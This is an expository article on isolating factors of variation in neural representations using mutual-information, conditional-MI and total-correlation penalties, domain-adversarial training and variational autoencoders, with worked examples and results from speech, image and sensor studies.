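# Isolating factors of variation with mutual-information penalties and domain-adversarial training

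## Factors, representations and statistical dependence

A neural network that works on images, speech or text first uses an encoder to convert each input x into a vector of numbers z, called the representation of the input. Many properties of the input affect the same coordinates of z. In a voice recording, for example, changing the speaker, the sentence, the mood or the microphone changes most of z. Disentangled representation learning tries to encode each property in a separate part of z. Engineers want this so that they can change the voice in a recording and keep the words, stop a model from using a person's sex or race, or make a model trained on one hospital's scans work in another hospital.

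One family of methods adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the statistical dependence between parts of the representation, or between the representation and a label it should not encode. Researchers usually measure this dependence with mutual information. Domain-adversarial training uses a classifier for a similar purpose. Researchers train the classifier to predict which domain an input came from (a domain is a source of data, such as one hospital or one camera), and they train the encoder to make the classifier fail.

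### A voice recording in two blocks

A factor of variation is a property that differs between data points and helped to produce them. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, reserve the term for properties that matter to the task and call the rest nuisances. If the task is to describe photographs of fruit, colour is a factor and the shadow on the table is a nuisance. The same property can be either, depending on the task, so a speaker's identity is a nuisance for transcription but a factor for voice login.

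Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the words from the voice. They froze an existing speech encoder and re-expressed its output as 5,120 units, of which 256 are active at any moment. They assigned each unit to either a linguistic block, for the speech sounds (phones), or a paralinguistic block, for the speaker, the emotion and the melody of the voice. A block is a group of coordinates meant to carry one factor or one family of factors. They used labels during training to specify what each block should contain.

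Those labels did not keep the other information out. When Guta and colleagues trained a new classifier on the finished linguistic block, it identified the correct speaker out of 251 in 99.8% of cases. Such a classifier, trained only after the encoder is frozen, is called an attacker, and the information it recovers is called leakage. The team then added adversaries, which are classifiers that try to predict the unwanted factor during training while the encoder is trained to make them fail. The attacker's accuracy fell to 6.2%, compared with about 0.4% for random guessing. The separation also raised the error rate for phones read from the linguistic block from 4.5% to 10.0%. It was less complete on podcast speech, where the attacker still identified the speaker 20.7% of the time.

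Guta and colleagues also took 250 pairs of recordings by different people, joined the linguistic block of the first recording to the paralinguistic block of the second, and decoded the result. A classifier identified the second person's voice in 98% of the pairs, and the decoded speech kept 99.6% of the first person's phones.

For this experiment, a representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only the coordinate or block assigned to it. Almudévar and Ortega note that the field has no agreed definition. A widely cited alternative requires that a change in one coordinate correspond to a change in one factor. A representation can easily meet this second definition without meeting the first. If three coordinates all encode the speaker and nothing else, each coordinate depends on a single factor, but a change of speaker changes all three.

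### Separating, splitting and removing

Work on disentanglement covers three different jobs, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for another.

The most ambitious goal is to separate all the factors, usually without labels. Shapes3D, a common dataset for this, consists of computer-drawn scenes in which six factors vary: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal outcome, in which the coordinate for shape changes with the shape and stays constant when any other factor changes.

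Splitting a representation into two blocks is less demanding than separating every factor. In the voice experiment, the paralinguistic block may mix speaker, emotion and pitch in any way, and the split succeeds as long as the phones are in the other block. Both blocks are kept, and together they reconstruct the encoder's output.

Removing a factor from a representation permanently discards information. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, distinguished features that are invariant to a factor, which have lost it, from disentangled features, which keep it in a known place. They recommended disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little as is practical, because nobody can be sure in advance which factors a later task will need. That advice does not apply to a factor that later users must not recover, such as a patient's identity, because a block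 of features that encodes the identity would let them recover it.

Removal can also fail without visible signs. Guta and colleagues tested Eta-WavLM, which estimates the speaker's contribution to a speech representation with a linear formula and subtracts it. Speaker identification accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 95.4%.

### Measuring dependence

All the penalties rest on a few quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

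H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the same values:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

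It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when p and q are the same. For continuous variables, the sum becomes an integral over densities.

Mutual information (MI) applies this comparison to a pair of variables. It is the divergence between their actual joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, which is the product of the two separate (marginal) distributions:

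I(X;Y) = KL( p(x,y) ‖ p(x) p(y) ) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose a small corpus contains recordings of two speakers, Ana and Ben, reading two sentences, a greeting and a question. Ana reading the greeting and Ben reading the question each make up 40% of the recordings, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Each speaker and each sentence so accounts for half of the recordings, but each speaker reads one of the sentences 80% of the time. The sentence has 1 bit of uncertainty when the speaker is unknown and h(0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits when the speaker is known, where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability q. The two factors therefore share 1 − 0.72 ≈ 0.28 bits of information.

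Dividing the mutual information between two variables by the entropy of one gives the proportion of that variable's uncertainty that knowing the other removes. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) applied this measure to SD-HuBERT, a speech model that sorts whole utterances into categories. The categories were supposed to reflect what people said, but knowing an utterance's category removed 61% of the uncertainty about who was speaking.

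Correlation is too weak for this purpose because it measures only linear relationships. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) gives the example of four equally likely points, (−1,0), (1,0), (0,−1) and (0,1). The two coordinates have zero correlation, but if the first is −1, the second must be 0. Their mutual information is 1 bit.

Total correlation (TC) extends MI to any number of variables:

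TC(Z₁,…,Zₙ) = KL( p(z₁,…,zₙ) ‖ p(z₁)···p(zₙ) ) = Σ H(Zᵢ) − H(Z₁,…,Zₙ)

For two variables, total correlation (TC) equals mutual information (MI). Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have a TC of −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.8 gives −½ ln(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.51 nats. The value grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, whereas two yes-or-no variables can share at most 1 bit. With three or more variables, TC also includes dependence that is absent from every pair. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third, and the TC is 1 bit.

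Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the dependence between X and Y that remains once a third variable C is known:

I(X;Y|C) = Σ p(c) KL( p(x,y|c) ‖ p(x|c) p(y|c) ) = H(X|C) − H(X|Y,C)

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, illustrate conditional mutual information (CMI) with chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes. Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head, but national wealth explains much of the link, so the CMI given wealth is lower than the mutual information (MI). Conditioning can also increase the dependence. Two independent fair coin flips have zero MI, but their CMI given whether they match is 1 bit.

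The choice between the plain and the conditional measure matters because some dependence exists in the world and is not introduced by the encoder. The wording of a sentence constrains how its pitch rises and falls, so a representation of the words cannot have zero correlation with pitch, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (2026).

The choice of penalty depends on the goal. To separate all factors without labels, researchers penalise the total correlation (TC) of the coordinates. To split a representation into blocks a and b, they penalise I(a;b) or its conditional form. To remove a labelled factor s, they penalise I(z;s). An encoder that outputs a constant brings all of these quantities to zero, so the penalty always needs a second term that rewards useful content, such as accurate reconstruction or correct prediction.

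### Estimating dependence by shuffling

The formulas require probability densities, which are rarely available for a neural representation. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) points out that the distribution of z over a dataset is a mixture with one component for every data point, so evaluating it even once takes a pass through all the data. However, drawing samples from it takes little computation, and samples are enough to estimate the quantities the formulas define.

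Researchers compute a speaker block a and a sentence block b for each recording in a batch. Pairs from the same recording are samples from the joint density p(a,b). Randomly permuting the b blocks across the batch pairs most speaker blocks with the sentence block of another recording. This removes the dependence between a and b but preserves the distribution of each block, so in a large batch the new pairs are close to samples from the product p(a)p(b). Researchers then train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the original pairs from the shuffled ones.

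Let D(a,b) be the probability, according to the discriminator, that a pair is genuine. If paired and shuffled examples are equally common, Bayes' rule fixes the best possible answer:

D(a,b) = p(a,b) / [ p(a,b) + p(a)p(b) ]

Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominator, as a derivation in *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) also shows:

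D(a,b) / (1 − D(a,b)) = p(a,b) / [ p(a)p(b) ]

The right-hand side is the ratio inside the definition of MI. Averaging its logarithm over the genuine pairs therefore gives an estimate of I(a;b).

To check this on the corpus of Ana and Ben, suppose each block records its factor perfectly. Ana with the greeting has probability 0.4 among genuine pairs and 0.25 among shuffled ones, so the best discriminator outputs 0.4/0.65 ≈ 0.62 and the ratio is 1.6. For Ana with the question, the output is 0.1/0.35 ≈ 0.29 and the ratio is 0.4. The average log ratio over genuine pairs is 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28 bits, the same figure as before. The best discriminator still classifies only 65% of pairs correctly, so the blocks can be dependent even when its accuracy is modest.

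Small changes to the shuffling give estimates of TC and CMI. For TC, Kim and Mnih permute each coordinate separately across the batch. For CMI with a categorical label c, the shuffling is done only among examples with the same label. The discriminator's odds then estimate p(a,b,c) / [ p(a|c) p(b,c) ], the ratio used in *Conditional Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019).

Training alternates between the discriminator, which learns to tell the two sets apart, and the encoder, which is updated to lower the estimated dependence. Kim and Mnih found this stable when batches were large enough; batches of 64 examples worked well for ten coordinates. The estimate is only as good as the discriminator. If the discriminator detects no dependence, it outputs ½ for every pair, and the estimate is zero even if the blocks are dependent.

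### Linear mixtures and unpredictable units

The idea of recovering hidden causes by looking for independent ones predates deep learning. Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten introduced independent component analysis (ICA) in the mid-1980s. Its textbook case is a room in which several people talk at once and an equal number of microphones each record a different weighted sum of the voices. This can be written as x = As, where s holds the original signals, A is an unknown mixing matrix and x holds the recordings. The goal of ICA is to find a matrix B that makes the components of Bx independent, and one standard method is to minimise the MI between them.

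Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, describe when this works. If the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, any independent components that B produces are the true sources, up to their order, scale and sign. The method fails with more than one Gaussian source because rotating uncorrelated Gaussian variables of equal variance does not change their joint distribution, so the data cannot determine the angle. The guarantee also requires linear mixing and does not hold for the nonlinear mixtures that neural networks have to undo.

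Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, extended the aim to nonlinear networks. Each output unit yᵢ of the encoder has its own predictor Pᵢ, a small network that estimates yᵢ from all the other units. The predictors are trained to minimise the squared error Σ(Pᵢ − yᵢ)², and the encoder is trained to maximise it. A unit carries information that the others do not if they cannot predict it better than a constant guess would. In practice, Schmidhuber computed one gradient and flipped its sign for the encoder, a technique that later reappeared as gradient reversal in domain-adversarial training.

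The experiments were small and the results mixed. With 16 equally likely input patterns and four output units, one version of the algorithm found a fully independent code that kept all the information in 1 run out of 10. Another version, with a different training schedule, succeeded in 9 out of 10, but it also received its inputs in a more compact form, so the schedule may not explain the difference. When there were more units than the patterns required, the spare units stayed at a constant value in successful runs.

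Schmidhuber also found that predictors with a hidden layer gave better results than linear ones. A linear predictor cannot detect that one unit encodes whether two others differ, and the encoder is not trained to remove redundancy that the predictor misses.

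## Checking for correlated factors and choosing which independence to require

Before adding a penalty, engineers need to count how often the values of the factors occur together in the training data. If the factors depend on each other, a penalty that demands independent blocks will damage the representation. For the corpus of Ana and Ben, the count looks like this:

| | Greeting | Question |
|---|---|---|
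| Ana | 40% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 40% |

If the factors were independent, every cell would hold 25%, and the 0.28 bits of mutual information (MI) calculated earlier measure the departure from that. A small dataset gives a value slightly above zero even for independent factors. Shuffling one column of labels and recomputing the MI shows how large it gets by chance. Many papers report a correlation coefficient instead. For two evenly split yes-or-no factors, a coefficient of 0.6 corresponds to the table above, and a coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to cells of 45% and 5%, or 0.53 bits. When one of the factors is the domain, the same count shows whether classes are unevenly spread over domains.

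### Why independent blocks lose information

Call the two factors s₁ and s₂ and their blocks z₁ and z₂. Funke and colleagues proved that if the factors share information, forcing I(z₁;z₂) to zero leaves at least one block unable to determine its factor. A two-line proof uses the data-processing inequality, which states that computing something from a variable cannot add information about another variable:

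1. If z₁ determines s₁ and z₂ determines s₂, each factor is a function of its block, so I(z₁;z₂) ≥ I(s₁;s₂).
2. Since I(s₁;s₂) > 0, the blocks cannot be independent.

Applying the chain rule for mutual information twice also gives the size of the loss:

H(s₁|z₁) + H(s₂|z₂) ≥ I(s₁;s₂) − I(z₁;z₂)

If the blocks are independent, the encoder for Ana and Ben therefore loses at least 0.28 bits of information about the speaker and the sentence combined, even with more data or a larger network.

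### A worked example with two Gaussian factors

Funke and colleagues worked out the consequences exactly in a simple case. Two unit-variance Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.8 in training and 0 at test time. The model receives a noisy observation of each factor, x₁ = s₁ + n₁ and x₂ = s₂ + n₂, and predicts both factors as ŝ = Mx, where M is a matrix. Because the observations are already separate, a disentangled model should predict each factor from its own observation. In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.

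| Training objective | Matrix M | Variance explained, training | Variance explained, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision alone | [0.81, 0.14; 0.14, 0.81] | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Supervision and MI penalty | [1.07, −0.46; −0.46, 1.07] | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Supervision and CMI penalty | [1, 0; 0, 1] | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Funke and colleagues give a noise variance of 0.01, but their percentages follow from a variance of 0.1. The percentages in the last row also require scaling the identity matrix by 1/1.1, because the unscaled identity explains 90.0%.

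With supervision alone, the best matrix is the covariance between factors and observations times the inverse covariance of the observations:

M = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] × [1.1, 0.8; 0.8, 1.1]⁻¹ = [0.807, 0.140; 0.140, 0.807]

The prediction of s₁ gives x₂ a weight of 0.14 because, in training, the second observation helps average out the noise in the first. Once the correlation is gone, x₂ only adds error. The mean squared error becomes 0.193² + 0.140² + 0.1 × (0.807² + 0.140²) ≈ 0.124, so the prediction explains 87.6% of the variance. If the correlation reversed to −0.8, it would explain 83.3%.

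The MI penalty makes the predictions worse even on the training data, because it pushes the model to make uncorrelated predictions of correlated quantities. Gaussian variables are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated. Since x₁ and x₂ are correlated, the model has to subtract 0.46 times the other observation from each prediction to make its two outputs independent.

The CMI penalty requires I(z₁;z₂|s₁) = 0 and I(z₁;z₂|s₂) = 0. Once s₁ is known, x₁ varies only because of its own noise, which is unrelated to x₂. Predicting each factor from its own observation therefore meets both conditions and is equally accurate at every correlation. On the training data, this model explains one percentage point less than one trained with supervision alone, because it does not use the correlation to reduce noise.

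### Conditioning on a factor's own label

Ana's speaker block unavoidably carries some information about the sentence, because it identifies Ana and Ana usually reads the greeting. But a block that encodes only the speaker is constant across Ana's recordings, so within them it cannot predict anything about the sentence block. If the two blocks are still related within her recordings, the speaker block must also encode something else, such as part of the wording. A penalty conditioned on the speaker label removes this extra information and leaves the unavoidable part.

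Conditioning on each label checks one block for information about the other factor. If the sentence block also encoded the speaker, a comparison within Ana's recordings would not reveal this, because the speaker does not vary there. The method therefore also needs a comparison within the greetings, where the speaker does vary.

Funke and colleagues enforce the conditions by shuffling blocks within each label value. For the voice corpus, the procedure is:

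1. Encode a batch, split each representation into one block per factor, and train a linear classifier on each block to predict its factor.
2. Take only the recordings with one value of one factor, such as those by Ana, and keep their blocks as genuine examples.
3. Make shuffled examples by joining each speaker block to the remaining blocks of another recording by Ana. With more than two factors, move the remaining blocks together.
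4. Do the same for Ben, and then for each value of every other factor.
5. Alternate between discriminator and encoder as before, but give the discriminator the label value as well, and also train the encoder to keep the linear classifiers accurate.

The procedure depends on the rare cells of the joint table. If Ana read only greetings and Ben only questions, the sentence would never vary within a speaker, and the speaker block could encode the sentence without any penalty.

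The first image experiment used pairs of handwritten MNIST digits, placed side by side. Each digit was a 3 or an 8, and in training the two usually matched. Grey masks covered parts of the digits. A partly hidden 8 can look like a 3, so using the neighbouring digit improves accuracy in training. At test time, Funke and colleagues varied the correlation from matching pairs to mismatched ones. The model trained with the CMI penalty kept about the same accuracy, while the models trained with supervision alone or with the MI penalty failed under the shift. When the masks were small, supervision alone already did well. The CMI penalty therefore matters most when the input is ambiguous and the correlation is strong.

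Their second image experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as sex and smiling. They selected images so that the two attributes had a correlation of 0.8, with most men smiling and most women not. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions in each group on validation images with the same correlation. The last column is the unweighted average of the four groups' percentages.

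| Training objective | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision alone | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% | 22.8% |
| Supervision and MI penalty | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% | 22.3% |
| Supervision and CMI penalty | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% | 15.5% |

The CMI penalty cut the error rate on non-smiling men from 49% to 25% but about doubled it on the common groups. This is worthwhile if the correlation may change or if mistakes on rare groups are especially harmful, as in decisions about people. If future data will have the same correlation and only total accuracy matters, supervision alone is better. The MI penalty also helped the rare groups, but the extra errors on the common groups cancelled the gain.

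The method needs labels, but not for every image. The full experiment used 10,260 images with both labels, and the CMI penalty still performed best when Funke and colleagues cut the labels to as few as 513 per attribute. The shuffling for a label can also use images that have only that label. The computation required grows with the number of attributes and the number of values of each, whereas shuffling for the MI penalty takes a constant amount. Someone also has to decide in advance which correlations the model should not use.

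Labels must also be discrete, since shuffling requires several examples with exactly the same value. Sorting a continuous factor such as age into bands gives discrete labels, but age would still vary within each band and could still be related to the other factor. Variation within an ordinary class can also be related to the other factor.

### Hidden subgroups within a class

In *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, Hu and Chen (2026) give the example of a phone that recognises its user's activity from motion data. The label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and one user may hardly ever walk briskly. The kind of walk therefore carries information about the user, even among recordings labelled "walking".

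Requiring independence conditional on the activity label is now too strict. Within "walking", the two-line proof applies again, with the kind of walk in place of s₁ and the user in place of s₂. If the blocks are independent within this class, either the activity block loses information about the kind of walk or the user block loses information about the user. Losing the kind of walk makes activities harder to recognise, because brisk walking resembles running and a model that cannot represent brisk walking separately confuses the two.

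Hu and Chen measured the damage in a simulation with four attributes. Two of the attributes had three subgroups under each value, and the subgroups of the two values alternated along a line. A model trained with supervision alone predicted the first attribute with 96.5% accuracy when the correlations were the same as in training and 53.9% when they were reversed. With the label-based CMI penalty, accuracy was about 51% in both cases, barely better than guessing between two values. The penalty also reduced accuracy on an attribute without subgroups from 99.9% to 52.5%, because that attribute was correlated with the first attribute's subgroups.

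Their remedy, CoDID, finds the subgroups by clustering and shuffles only within a cluster. It alternates between training the encoder and clustering the activity block within each class, and infers the number of clusters from the data. Splitting one real subgroup into two clusters does little harm, since a later step can merge them, but mixing two subgroups in one cluster brings back the original problem. The penalty then blurs the boundary between them, which makes the next clustering worse, and the errors grow.

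To stop this, CoDID gives different weights to the shuffled pairs. Suppose a cluster has equal numbers of strolls and brisk walks, with user A accounting for three quarters of the brisk walks and user B for three quarters of the strolls. Among real examples, each frequent combination makes up 37.5% and each rare one 12.5%. Shuffling makes all four 25%, so the discriminator can tell the two sets apart even if neither block contains any extra information. Weights of 1.5 on the frequent combinations and 0.5 on the rare ones restore the original proportions.

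The real subgroups are unknown, so a small network learns the weights. It outputs a set of weights, the encoder takes one training step with them, and the network then adjusts them based on how well the activity block still predicts the activity and how well the blocks together reconstruct the input. The weights also help correct the clustering, because two examples in one cluster with very different weights probably belong to different subgroups, and CoDID tends to separate them.

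Hu and Chen compared CoDID with 14 other methods on seven datasets. On the three image datasets, they built in the hidden correlations and reversed them for the test. On the four sensor datasets, they kept the natural correlations and tested on new users or new operating conditions. The table shows the accuracy on the main attribute.

| Dataset | Supervision alone | Label-based CMI | Best earlier method | CoDID |
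|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 79.2% | 58.5% | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Coloured clothing | 77.8% | 61.8% | 79.3% | 84.1% |
| Dogs on backgrounds | 55.6% | 53.0% | 56.0% | 68.3% |
| UCI-HAR (activity) | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| RealWorld (activity) | 64.6% | 65.4% | 66.0% | 70.9% |
| HHAR (activity) | 80.8% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 88.4% |
| MFD (machine faults) | 72.7% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 90.7% |

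CoDID beat the best earlier method by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Label-based CMI did much worse than supervision alone on the digits and the clothing, where the subgroups were strongly correlated with colour by design. On the sensor data, it did about as well as supervision alone or better, so hidden subgroups do not always make label-based CMI harmful.

It is less certain that CoDID succeeds because it finds the right subgroups. Its largest gain was on the dog images, where the classes were working dog and pet dog and the subgroups were 20 breeds, but its clusters matched the breeds with only 25.6% accuracy. Part of the gain may come from learning to reconstruct the input, which supervision alone does not require. When large parts of the clothing images were hidden, CoDID did worse than a version that received the true subgroups. CoDID and label-based CMI had among the longest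 training times of the methods compared.

### Correlated factors without labels

Researchers first studied this problem in methods that use no labels. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on images with artificially correlated factors. In Shapes3D, for instance, large objects appeared mainly at one end of the range of viewing angles and small objects at the other. Most of the models used one of six methods that reward independent coordinates.

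The models tended to mix the correlated pair. One coordinate followed the main trend, changing size and angle together, and another represented deviations from it. A score of how hard size and angle are to separate rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 at the strongest correlation, while the score for the typical uncorrelated pair stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller on two other datasets, where the scores for the correlated pairs rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

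Träuble and colleagues also proved that the best solution for these methods mixes the correlated factors. The models generate images from independently sampled coordinates. If one coordinate controlled size and another controlled angle, size and angle would vary independently in the generated images, so combinations that are rare in the data would appear too often. A model can match the data exactly only if its coordinates mix the correlated factors.

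A few labels can correct much of this mixing afterwards. With 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two mixed coordinates to size and angle, which lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17; 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. They also trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without specifying which one, and these models often separated the factors perfectly even under strong correlation. Such pairs are easy to make with a simulator or take from neighbouring video frames, but photographs can't provide pairs in which only a person's sex or ancestry differs.

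In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) replaced independence with a weaker requirement, factorised support. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. It is factorised if any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others, even if some combinations are rare. In the corpus of Ana and Ben, speaker and sentence are dependent, but the support is factorised because all four cells of the table contain recordings.

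To turn this into a penalty, Roth and colleagues take two coordinates at a time and form every combination of the values that occur in a batch. For each combination, they measure the distance to the nearest real example, and the penalty is the largest of these distances:

d = max over combinations c of [ min over examples e of distance(c, e) ]

They sum the penalty over all pairs of coordinates and, as with the other penalties, combine it with a term that rewards accurate reconstruction.

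They scored the results from 0 to 100 by how far each coordinate corresponds to a single factor. On Shapes3D without correlations, adding the penalty to a standard method raised the score from 70.7 to 91.2. When one factor was correlated with all the others, the score rose from 38.0 to 63.5, and with three correlated pairs, from 37.1 to 47.9. The penalty helped in every case, but scores were still much lower under strong correlation. A batch may contain no example of a rare combination, and the penalty then penalises the representation for the gap. In Hu and Chen's comparison, factorised support reached 66.5% on the coloured digits, which was better than label-based CMI but worse than supervision alone. On the RealWorld activity data it reached only 48.9%.

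Another option is to avoid penalizing dependence. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model to find parts that still form valid images when mixed between examples under rules the researcher sets. On Shapes3D, its score on the same kind of scale fell only from 84 to 80 when three pairs of factors were correlated. The experiment used three training runs per setting. The mixing rules also have to suit the factors.

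### Why the cause of the correlation matters

The joint table shows that two factors are dependent but not why, and the right penalty depends on the reason. For classifiers that should ignore an attribute such as scanner type, *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) proves that no single independence condition is correct for every dataset. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) likewise warns that a method suited to one causal structure may perform poorly under another.

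Suppose a model has to recognise a disease in chest X-rays. Patients with the disease often receive a drainage tube, visible in the image, so the label (the disease) affects the attribute (the tube). In another dataset, where the attribute is the scanner, the collectors may have taken most of the sick patients from a ward with a particular scanner. In both cases, Kaur and colleagues show that the disease features should be independent of the attribute among patients with the same label.

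Suppose instead that one clinic has an old scanner and also diagnoses the disease on weaker evidence, although its patients are no sicker than elsewhere. The clinic affects the scanner and the label but not the disease, so the features of the disease are independent of the scanner across all patients. Among patients with a positive diagnosis, however, those from clinics that require stronger evidence have more severe disease, so the features and the scanner are related. A penalty conditioned on the label would remove real information about severity, so the unconditional penalty is correct.

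This does not contradict Funke and colleagues, who also assume that a common cause links the factors. In their setting, the common cause changes what is visible in the image, such as whether a man smiles, so the block has to reflect that change. In the clinic example, the common cause changes only the label, and the model should not reproduce that part of the label. *MIMM-X* (2025), a method for medical images, minimises the plain MI between the block for the disease and those for all the unwanted factors. By the same reasoning, this penalty suits the clinic example but not the drainage tube example.

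The choice made a large difference when Kaur and colleagues tested classifiers on coloured and rotated digits, with colour related to the class and rotation unrelated to it. Accuracy was 25.2% with ordinary training, 24.1% with unconditional independence, 32.2% with independence conditional on the label, and 54.1% with their own method, which sets a separate condition for each attribute. The comparison favours their method because it uses attribute labels, whereas the standard versions of the other two conditions use only the domain. The cause of a correlation generally cannot be determined from the data alone, so the choice requires someone who knows how the data were produced.

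| Labels available | How the factors occur together | Independence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors | Independently | Plain independence of the blocks |
| Both factors | Correlated in what the input shows, with every combination present | Independence given each factor's own label |
| Both factors | Correlated, with subgroups of a class also tied to the other factor | Independence given the subgroup, found by clustering if necessary |
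| Class and unwanted attribute | Correlated only because a common cause affects the attribute and the labelling | Plain independence of the class block from the attribute |
| None, or about a hundred | Correlated, with every combination possible | Factorised support, or a correction with the few labels |
| Any | One factor always determines the other | No condition separates them; collect the missing combinations |

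## Separating unlabelled factors with a total correlation penalty

Without labels for factors such as speaker or colour, a penalty can only be defined on the coordinates of the representation. The most widely studied approach therefore penalises the total correlation (TC) of all the coordinates, assuming that the factors behind the data vary independently. Most of this work builds on the variational autoencoder.

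### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a second network, the decoder, which reconstructs the input x from its representation z. In 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each coordinate of z, and z is a random draw from the resulting Gaussian, q(z|x). The decoder defines p(x|z), the probability of an input given its representation. To generate new data, a user draws z from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), and decodes it. Under the usual prior, the coordinates of z are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

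Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log probability of the data under the model, but computing it requires an integral over every possible z. Researchers instead maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The average E is over draws of z from q(z|x). The ELBO falls short of log p(x) by the KL divergence between q(z|x) and the true distribution p(z|x), which is never negative. Its first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises an input's distribution for differing from the prior, and for Gaussians it has a simple form:

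KL = ½ Σ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ² )

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to the penalty and gives the decoder no information. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.8 nats.

In 2017, Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, report published values of β from 4 to 250, depending on the dataset. The heavier penalty often separated factors better than an ordinary VAE did, but it made reconstructions blurrier. It was also unclear why the penalty should separate factors at all, since the formula above adds up a separate term for each coordinate and does not compare coordinates with each other.

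### Splitting the KL term into three parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, explained the effect by averaging the KL term over the dataset. Number the training examples from 1 to N and write q(z|n) for the distribution of z for example n. The distribution of z over the whole dataset, called the aggregated posterior, is then q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z|n), and q(zⱼ) is its marginal for coordinate j. The derivation has three steps:

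1. Write the average KL term as E[ log q(z|n) − log p(z) ], where the average is over a random example n and a draw of z from q(z|n).
2. Add and subtract log q(z) and log Π q(zⱼ), then group the terms into three ratios: E[ log q(z|n)/q(z) ] + E[ log q(z)/Π q(zⱼ) ] + E[ log Π q(zⱼ)/p(z) ].
3. Because the prior is a product over coordinates, split the last ratio into one KL divergence for each coordinate.

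The result is:

average KL = I(z;n) + TC(z) + Σ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

The first term is the index-code mutual information (MI), which measures how well z identifies the example it came from. The second is the total correlation of the coordinates. The third is the dimension-wise KL, which measures how far each coordinate's distribution over the dataset is from its prior.

Suppose a representation has two Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 1 over the dataset, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. For any single input, each coordinate has a variance of 0.1. The average KL term is then 2.30 nats, of which ½ ln(0.36/0.01) ≈ 1.79 is index-code MI, 0.51 is TC, and none is dimension-wise KL. If the correlation disappears and the variances stay the same, the KL term is still 2.30 nats, but all of it is now index-code MI. Independent coordinates therefore give the decoder more information for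 the same penalty, which is why even an ordinary VAE tends somewhat towards independence.

Chen and colleagues gave the three terms separate weights, α, β and γ. Raising α removes information about the input, which harms reconstruction and can erase factors altogether. Raising γ changes the scale and shape of each coordinate's distribution, but not how the coordinates are related. Raising β penalises only the dependence between coordinates. The β-VAE raises all three weights together, whereas Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE raises only β. With β = 6, the penalty in the example is 1.79 + 6 × 0.51 ≈ 4.86 nats for the correlated coordinates and still 2.30 nats for the independent ones.

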